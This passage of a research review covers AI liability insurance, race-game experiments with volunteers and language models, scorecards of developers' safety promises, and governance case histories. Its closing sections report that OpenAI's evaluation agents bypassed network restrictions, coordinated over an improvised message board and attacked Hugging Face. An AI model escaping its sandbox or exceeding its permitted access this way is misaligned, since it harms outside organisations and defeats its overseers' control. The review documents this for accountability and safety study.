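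At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or about one day of Anthropic's revenue. Even a large discount for good behaviour would be tiny compared with the billions a company might lose by delaying a model for three months. An insurer would have much more influence through its right to refuse cover. If a developer couldn't legally operate without a policy, refusal would be a form of stop authority, held by an organisation that loses money when a disaster happens.

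Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a larger AI insurance market, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

### Layers of cover for larger disasters

Even $2 billion is very little compared with the losses in the worst cases. Trout and colleagues propose several layers of cover, in which private insurers would pay first and a mutual of frontier developers would add more. They model the mutual on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which belongs to the companies that run US nuclear plants.

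Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from other investors, who pay in advance and earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Victims could be confident that the money existed, but the bonds are an expensive form of cover and provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market. Investors would also know much less about a model's dangers than its developer does.

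The government would cover losses beyond these layers. It already does this for US nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, after insurers pay about the first $500 million and the nuclear industry jointly pays about the next $13 billion. The same private layers would cover only about 1.4% of a $1 trillion AI disaster, so taxpayers would bear nearly all of it. They would probably do so even without a government promise, since a government can't credibly refuse to help after a catastrophe. By promising cover in advance, the government could charge developers for it and require security measures in return. Free cover would encourage developers to take more risk, and there is some evidence that the US terrorism insurance programme has had that effect.

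Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the report's co-authors, favours higher damages for near misses. Suppose an accident does $1 billion of harm but had a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion. A court could add $10 billion in damages for the risk of the larger disaster. The developer would still be solvent, so the threat of paying would deter it more effectively than the threat of damages for the full disaster, which it couldn't pay. But the court would have to estimate the 1% probability.

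### Can insurers price a catastrophe that has never happened?

Critics doubt that insurers could set a sensible price. If the yearly chance of a full payout on a $2 billion policy is somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 20, the expected annual cost is somewhere between $2 million and $100 million. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, argue based on the record of cyber insurance that insurers will also struggle to tell careful AI developers from careless ones.

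Trout replies that a government agency would face the same uncertainty. An insurer can still demand particular safeguards and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. Even a crude price would make a developer pay something towards risks it now ignores.

Trout also points out that insurers have coped with shocks they knew were possible. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks, US cyber insurers paid out only about 32 cents per dollar of premium. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and got through Covid-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers had overlooked the risk and lost heavily. The cyber record is weaker evidence than it looks, because insurers did well partly by excluding or tightly limiting coverage for the worst attacks, the kind of risk that Trout wants them to accept.

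### Would liability hold back useful products?

Liability can block a release that would do more good than harm. In the strict liability example above, the developer held back a model that would have earned it $3 billion and caused $5 billion of expected harm. If customers would also have gained $4 billion more than they paid, society lost $2 billion by going without it.

Trout's proposal reduces this problem by applying strict liability only to catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers can already punish a developer for ordinary faults by leaving. A government could also subsidise especially valuable uses, such as medical research, to encourage developers to offer them while still making developers pay for any harm they cause. In studies of ordinary products, greater liability has encouraged innovation in some cases and discouraged it in others.

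A lack of insurance can hold products back too. US electricity companies wouldn't invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI and calls for government action to build up the insurance market. But if insurers refuse to cover a product because they think it is too dangerous, slower adoption may be the right result.

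### What claims data could and couldn't settle

Claims records could show which AI failures are common, what they cost, and whether clients with a particular safeguard have fewer of them. Anaesthetists learned a great deal from a project that pooled malpractice claims. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply, and premiums fell as well.

Such records would be much less useful for estimating the risk of catastrophes. If five developers operated for ten years without a catastrophe, and the risk stayed constant, the data would rule out only a yearly chance above about 6% per developer, at 95% confidence. An insurer couldn't use them to tell a 1% chance from a 0.001% chance, although the right premium would be a thousand times higher for the first.

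The risk won't stay constant either. Trout and colleagues say that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people setting prices, while the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, agents could handle tasks eight times as long after the year it might take an insurer to learn from an accident. Near misses are more common than disasters and could provide earlier warnings, but developers may not want to report them if victims could use the reports in court. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation.

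## Experiments with simulated development races

Economic models assume that firms work out their best move. Researchers can test whether people behave that way by paying volunteers to play a simplified race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online volunteers play rival companies developing a technology. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) then gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

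### How the game works

In each round, both players choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step, and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Safe development also has a cost, so an unsafe choice earns 1.4 more units of play money that round, whatever the rival does. The players then see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

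Each unsafe choice raises a player's risk of a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. Only the winner, or players who tie, can suffer a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. A player who always chooses the unsafe option faces the maximum risk, and one who chooses it in half the rounds faces half that risk.

Volunteers received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on the race and on a short gambling task.

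The game's formulas give these average earnings, in units of play money, for players who never change their approach:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Both always unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

A player who stays safe against an unsafe rival earns only 5.4. At 10%, the unsafe choice is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, two safe players do best, but each needs to trust the other to stay safe.

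### People took risks at every level

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time on average when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%.

They had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found practically no difference (about 0.03 standard deviations). Game theory predicts a large difference, with unsafe choices falling from 98% to 2% between those levels in Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of the theoretical model.

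The predicted fall depends on losing being safe, which is an odd feature of the game. At 90%, a player facing an always-unsafe rival can choose safe once and then copy the rival, finishing half a step behind. That earns an average of about 16.6 units with no risk of a setback, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival from the start. Few volunteers seem to have reasoned this way.

The 10% group chose the unsafe option more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

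### The rival's last move mattered most

Fernández Domingos and Han also examined what predicted each choice. The table converts their estimates into the effect on a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe option.

| Circumstance | Chance of choosing unsafe | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival chose unsafe in the last round | 70% | Strong |
| The player is one step further behind, after both chose safe | 57% | Borderline |
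| The player chose unsafe in the first round | 55% | Borderline |
| The maximum risk is 90% instead of 10% | 45% | Not significant |
| The player picked a gamble one level riskier in the earlier task | 49% | Not significant |

The paper's title gives falling behind more weight than the results support. Across all situations, being behind made no clear difference to how often players made unsafe choices. It was associated with more unsafe choices after a round in which both players had been safe, but the estimated association was reversed after a player's own unsafe choice. Even the first association was statistically significant only when the analysis included the player's first-round choice.

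The link with the rival's last move is stronger, but it doesn't prove that players copied each other. The link was about half as strong in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned to test either pattern when they registered the study, and they warn against treating the results as cause and effect. A researcher could test copying directly by pairing volunteers with a computer that chose at random.

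Every participant played against a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the extra money that each unsafe choice earned.

Other research on contests is mixed on who takes more risk. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) reviews several studies, including one by Taylor in which mutual fund managers who were ahead at an interim review took more risk and those who were behind took less. Fund managers resemble executives more than online volunteers do, so a developer with a comfortable lead won't necessarily be careful.

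### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and three of Google's Gemini Flash models. Most were small, cheap versions, and the developers have since released stronger ones. Each model played against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models. The models also reacted differently to the maximum risk. In the next table, the models' figures cover whole races, while the figures for people leave out the first round.

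| Unsafe choices, by maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%. These choices differ from people's but aren't necessarily bad, because they are close to the best that two matching players could make. However, a model playing against its own copy has a much more predictable rival than a real company does.

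People varied much more than most of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four rough types by their opening play and their responses to events. Half were aggressive starters who tended to respond to rivals in kind, 39% were cautious starters, and the rest split evenly between two smaller groups. GPT-5-nano fell into the cautious group 99% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was the only one of the seven models to appear in all four groups, though in different proportions from people.

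Pham and colleagues used a short description in the prompt to tell models that they were playing executives with a given attitude to risk, on a six-level scale. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 82 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 98 for GPT-5.4-nano. By contrast, the volunteers' attitudes to risk, as measured by the gambling task, had almost no connection with how they played.

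### Races with three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with more companies, using only the two OpenAI models.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as companies joined. Adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these figures can't isolate the effect of extra competition.

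When the prompt gave it no personality, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a bold personality, it did so 63% of the time when leading but 50% when last. A likely reason is that unsafe choices put a company in front, so the leaders were often those already taking the most risks. The same problem would affect any study of whether real companies are more careful when they lead or when they trail.

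### When a company asks a model for advice

Companies already use models to help judge risk. Anthropic, for instance, had Claude review its August risk assessment. There is no evidence that a developer has let a model decide on a release, but a chief executive might well ask a model how a rival will react or whether the company can risk a delay.

The advice a company gets from an AI model could depend on which model it uses and how its staff describe the company. An assistant whose instructions call the company bold might recommend moving fast, and an executive might mistake this for independent advice. Asking the same model again might not reveal the problem, since it can give much the same answer every time. Staff could check by asking several models and changing the description of the company.

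If every developer used the same model, its tendencies could influence the whole industry. That might help if the model recommended caution and each company expected the others to follow the advice. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025), which concerns ordinary markets, argues that firms find it harder to coordinate when each receives slightly different advice. But in the race game at 10% risk, a company that knew its rival would follow cautious advice could nearly double its earnings by ignoring the same advice.

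Pham and colleagues also doubt that models always understand the game. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17%. Larger models may do much better, but the researchers didn't give them the same test.

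In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a business setting. They gave five models conflicting advice from four executives and asked them to move money between a company's divisions. The plans mostly followed the rules, but all five models scored lowest on judging how bold to be. That is close to the judgment a developer makes when it decides whether to wait. The models were also fairly small, and each tried the 13 scenarios only once.

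### Role-playing with people who know the field

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build very powerful AI, and some of its players resemble real decision-makers much more closely. Teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Groups from AI companies played four of them, and in at least ten games most of the players worked in AI development or governance.

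No team delayed deploying the most powerful AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Companies often told governments that safety was vital but neglected it themselves, leaving safety work until the end or trying to get governments to pay for it. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, someone often broke the agreement.

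This is worrying because many of the players already knew about the dangers, and a disaster in the game could hurt everyone. But several teams often reached the most powerful AI on the final turn, when a player who waits may lose and nobody has to live with the result. The evidence is also informal, since it comes from the memories of three facilitators who helped design the game and had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games.

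### What carries over to a real developer

The volunteers played for £2, while a real delay could cost a developer billions of dollars. Larger stakes might make executives think harder, but they also make winning more attractive. Executives have colleagues and lawyers who can object, and they can talk to their rivals. On the other hand, the volunteers knew the exact chance of a setback and saw every move their rival made. A developer has to guess at both, so it might speed up because it wrongly suspects a competitor has.

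The game differs most from a real AI race in who gets hurt. In the game, a setback takes money only from a player who took risks and then won or tied. An AI disaster could also hurt people outside the race and careful competitors, so caution would protect a company less than it protects a player, as in the race that Gan modelled. But some people who would gamble with their own £2 might refuse to gamble with a stranger's safety, which this experiment did not test.

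*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) describes an experiment in which six players start with 40 units each and must together contribute 120 over ten rounds. If they fall short, each has a 90% chance of losing whatever they have left. If everyone contributes equally to reach the target, each keeps 20 units. If no one contributes, each keeps an average of 4. A player can still do better by letting the other five contribute the full 120. As the title indicates, letting software agents act for the players increased cooperation, so delegating to machines doesn't always make a group more reckless. But this game has no prize for finishing first, and the losses still fall only on the players.

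The race game also leaves out customers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a simulated market where language models act as the strategy teams of six AI companies. In one run, the companies spent between about 10% and 44% of their budgets on safety, and a critical incident reduced the leader's market share by 36 percentage points in a single round. Because the designers wrote the rules for how customers respond, the simulation can't establish that real customers would leave so quickly.

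Simulations with language models may be more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how often companies will take risks. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) studied conflict between states and found that models differed greatly in aggressiveness, but that the main effects of changing the game held within each model. Even comparisons of rules need checking with people, because in the development race a higher maximum risk made the Gemini models more careful but had little effect on GPT-5-nano.

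Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns in longer races. Researchers could also make each setback take money from a charity or a third volunteer, and recruit managers who decide in teams. Comparing those races with the original would show whether people become more careful when a setback costs someone else money.

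## Studies that check companies' conduct against their promises

Frontier developers have promised governments and the public that they will test their models, protect them from theft and report what they find. Researchers check these promises by splitting each one into specific items and giving points for each item they can find public evidence of. A company usually gets no points where researchers find no evidence, even though it may have kept the promise without telling anyone.

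### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to look for dangerous abilities in their models, share information about risks and keep model weights secure. The White House set no penalty for breaking a commitment and created no way to monitor the results.

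Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no items drawn from the commitments in the White House's own wording. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not affect the scores. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

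The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 items (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22; Apple had four.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already working in line with the commitments. If so, a high score doesn't show that a company changed its behaviour because of its promise.

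### How the scoring worked for model weights

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, a commitment with three items.

| Company | Stores weights securely | Has a programme to detect insider threats | Limits access to staff who need it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
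| Palantir | By default | By default | By default |
| Ten others | No | No | No |

Anthropic got no credit for the third item because its policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically mention model weights. OpenAI got credit for describing a service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. The two companies' actual practices may differ less than their scores do.

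Five companies earned 8 of the 48 possible points, which gives the 17% average in the paper's abstract. The paper's detailed tables give 23% because they include Palantir, a data analytics company that got all three points by default because it doesn't develop frontier models. Companies that said nothing scored zero, so 17% is closer to a minimum, and neither figure estimates how well companies protect their weights.

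Some of the zeros are hard to interpret. Meta got a zero for Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. The commitment covers only weights that a company keeps private or hasn't released yet, so Meta had to protect Llama 3.3's weights only until it released them.

Default points also raised other scores. Eight companies whose models don't produce images or sound got full marks for labelling such content as AI-generated. Without those points and Palantir's, the overall average would be about 50%.

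Several companies have published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with these accounts. Meta counted public documents about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws, but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems.

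### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company 35 questions. Five companies answered. The experts graded the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

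| Developer | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

In the first edition, published in December 2024, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed and the other four companies got a D+ or lower, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. The leaders' grades therefore rose during 2025 and then levelled off.

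A change in letter grade can exaggerate a small difference in score. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use in 2026, so some grades may have changed because the assessment changed. Both indicators are in the current harms area, where xAI got an F. Reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's chatbot to make sexual images, including of minors.

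Reviewers criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. They also noted that OpenAI had disclosed finishing outside testing only after a period of broad internal use. A serious danger found at that stage can still influence the release, but not the internal use that has already happened.

No detailed public reply from the developers to these grades has surfaced. xAI had answered the institute's earlier surveys but didn't answer this one.

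### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also agreed to publish safety policies, which were due by February 10, 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found soon after the deadline that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

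Ten of the 16 companies had published a policy by March 2025, judging by the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, though xAI's was a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from September 2025 or later, adds no new companies. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed in Seoul, still had no published policy in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

Findings about whether a company has published a policy are hard to dispute because anyone can check them. The promise not to deploy dangerous systems matters more, but outsiders can barely check it. To identify a violation, they would need to know that a company had judged a risk too high and deployed the system anyway, which the company has a strong incentive not to publish.

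### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Developers usually describe a model's tests and risks in a document called a system card or model card. In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish such reports for all major releases more powerful than existing models. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without such a report, while advertising it as the company's most capable model yet. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental, and it published a model card about three weeks after the release.

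OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model wasn't a frontier model. This may have been consistent with its White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than those already available, but OpenAI itself decided whether GPT-4.1 met that description.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, and didn't tell Fortune (2025) whether it planned to. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied publicly that the company had in fact tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published a model card about six weeks after the release. If Hendrycks was right, xAI's failure was one of disclosure, but people who used Grok 4 in those weeks had only his word for it.

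Reports on agents are often missing too. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that researchers who compile the AI Agent Index found only four agents with their own system cards. They found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 items they checked, and many of the gaps concerned safety. Leon Staufer, who led the work, criticizes many developers for describing the safety of the underlying language model but saying little about the agent built on it. An agent's tools and memory also affect what it does, so a reassuring report on the model can omit some of the risks.

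### Do the scores measure safety or disclosure?

These studies mostly measure what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have fulfilled the other seven privately and still scored zero on them. Secrecy can even be safer when it comes to protecting model weights, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. But at least one company earned each of the three points on weight security, so the others could probably publish similar information without much danger.

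A company can also score well while something is going badly wrong. The July 2026 index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to June 3. By then, the agents behind OpenAI's July break-ins had begun bypassing its network restrictions, but the reviewers had no way of knowing. They did sensibly advise OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it began.

The index also grades companies on current harms, drawing on safety benchmarks and reported incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead there as well, which suggests that better disclosure goes with better conduct to some extent. Meta is an exception, with a higher grade than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for its safety policy but a lower one for current harms.

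Researchers can avoid relying on what a company chooses to publish by testing the models themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker of how models behave as agents. The tracker found large differences between models, with the worst results among those with downloadable weights. However, such tests usually cover only models that outsiders can use, and they can't show who approved a release or whether anyone objected.

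Scoring silence as zero is reasonable if readers understand what the zero means. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of an openness index by the Stanford research centre CRFM, gives Mistral zero on explaining how it acquires training data, because the company has a policy of not discussing its data. That score is fair in an index of openness, but it isn't evidence that Mistral acquired the data improperly.

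### How much do the scorers' own views matter?

The Future of Life Institute's rubric reflects some of its strong opinions about AI. One indicator credits companies for answering the institute's own survey. Another credits them for endorsing an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could reject that statement and miss the credit.

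These two indicators are among ten in one of the six areas. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, the two together could change an overall score by at most about 0.14 points. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so the two indicators couldn't account for that gap. But either one could change a score by 0.07 points, more than OpenAI or xAI needed for a higher grade.

The choice of areas has a larger effect. One area, existential safety, covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ in it. Leaving it out would raise Anthropic to a B- and OpenAI to a C+, but the top three would stay in the same order. People who think such AI is far away could reasonably ignore the letter grades and still learn something from the ranking.

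The rubric can also favour companies from particular countries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that it graded companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China already regulated advanced AI, so its companies had less need for their own policies. The institute has since given reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each area. This makes the comparison fairer, but reviewers must now decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law.

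Wang and colleagues had less room for their own views because they took their items from the text the companies had signed. Even so, their two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, often because the commitments were vague. Their initial agreement rate was about 76%, compared with about 50% for two people who each say yes at random 53% of the time. OpenAI led Anthropic by one item, which is far too little to show which company kept its promises better.

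OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take the first three places in both the White House study and the 2026 index, even though the rubrics differ. This is some evidence that the scorers' opinions don't determine the broad ranking, though both groups relied heavily on the companies' own documents and could have made the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score, so critics can dispute any score. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel agreed or one strict reviewer lowered a company's grade.

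## Case histories of decisions under pressure

Outsiders can follow a few risk decisions almost step by step, because a lawsuit exposed private messages or a company published its own account. The best-documented cases all come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### OpenAI dismisses and rehires Sam Altman

In November 2023, a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Two of the members, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also ran the company. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Dismissing Altman required a majority of four votes, so without Brockman's vote, all four of the other members had to agree.

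Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. When the independent directors asked for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

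Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked her account with several of the other people involved, because it hadn't occurred to him.

The independent directors also had concerns. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

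On November 16 the four signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They announced the decision the next day and said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave few details.

The directors hadn't warned Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that he couldn't get a clear explanation from them, and he called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, as Piedmont Exedra recounts. The staff could now threaten to leave without risking unemployment, and more than 750 of about 800 did so in a letter to the board. Many also had money at stake. Press reports at the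 time described a planned sale of staff shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, which the turmoil endangered.

Murati was the first to sign. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay despite her complaints about him, and that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner complained that Murati never told her team how much she had influenced the board's decision.

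Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever disagreed, signed the staff letter and voted to bring Altman back. Altman returned after four days, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

Participants still disagree about Microsoft's role. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said he had tried to stabilise OpenAI. But in messages from that weekend, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement that D'Angelo was urging the board to accept. These messages are probably better evidence than what participants recalled in 2026, though the messages give only Altman's version.

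Directors also considered merging with Anthropic and putting its leaders in charge. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much more supportive of the idea than he was, and that Toner was the most supportive. Toner disputes this, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The talks ended almost immediately.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that they had acted within their powers, but without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct had not required them to remove him. Altman has since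 testified that there were misunderstandings and that he wasn't trying to deceive the board.

WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents, far more than any outsider has seen. But they worked for a committee of the new board, which had good reason to want the dispute settled.

Trust and safety are also hard to separate in this case. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about a colleague's view of an internal safety review for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever later conceded that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had expressed "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with the board. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with Musk, who was suing Altman.

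A board needs reliable information from its chief executive to judge when to stop a release, even if every model so far has been harmless. The directors could therefore have been protecting OpenAI's mission without objecting to any particular product. No court has decided whose account is right. The jury in Musk's lawsuit, which produced most of this testimony, found only that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

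The directors made avoidable mistakes. They relied heavily on one executive's evidence, appointed her to replace Altman without securing her public support, and gave staff and Microsoft little reason to accept the decision. A better-prepared board might have succeeded. But Microsoft could have offered to hire the staff no matter how well the board had prepared, so the directors' legal power depended on staff and Microsoft, who had no vote on the board.

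OpenAI later adopted new governance guidelines and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there at the time, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

### OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff had at least two chances to notice what their agents were doing before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

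| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| May | Engineers notice unauthorised traffic |
| June 27 | Staff trace an alert to the agents but let the evaluation continue |
| July 11 | Hugging Face comes under attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| September 21 | A UN scientific panel publishes a brief on the incident |

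According to the UN panel's brief, which Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, engineers didn't understand the significance of the May traffic until July. But *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that by late June, after an alert from a monitoring tool, staff had found agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI wiped the message board at one point, but this didn't stop the agents for long once the evaluations restarted.

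OpenAI's rules on releases offered little protection here. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The Safety and Security Committee therefore had no release to halt, and the decision fell to whoever was on call. Those staff presumably had more experience handling alerts than judging the risks of a research programme.

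Nobody has reported that an executive overruled a warning or that the evaluation continued because of a deadline. Continuing may have seemed to carry little risk, because no customers were involved and the agents were supposed to be isolated. Stopping would certainly have interrupted research, while the possible harm to an outside company was much harder to see.

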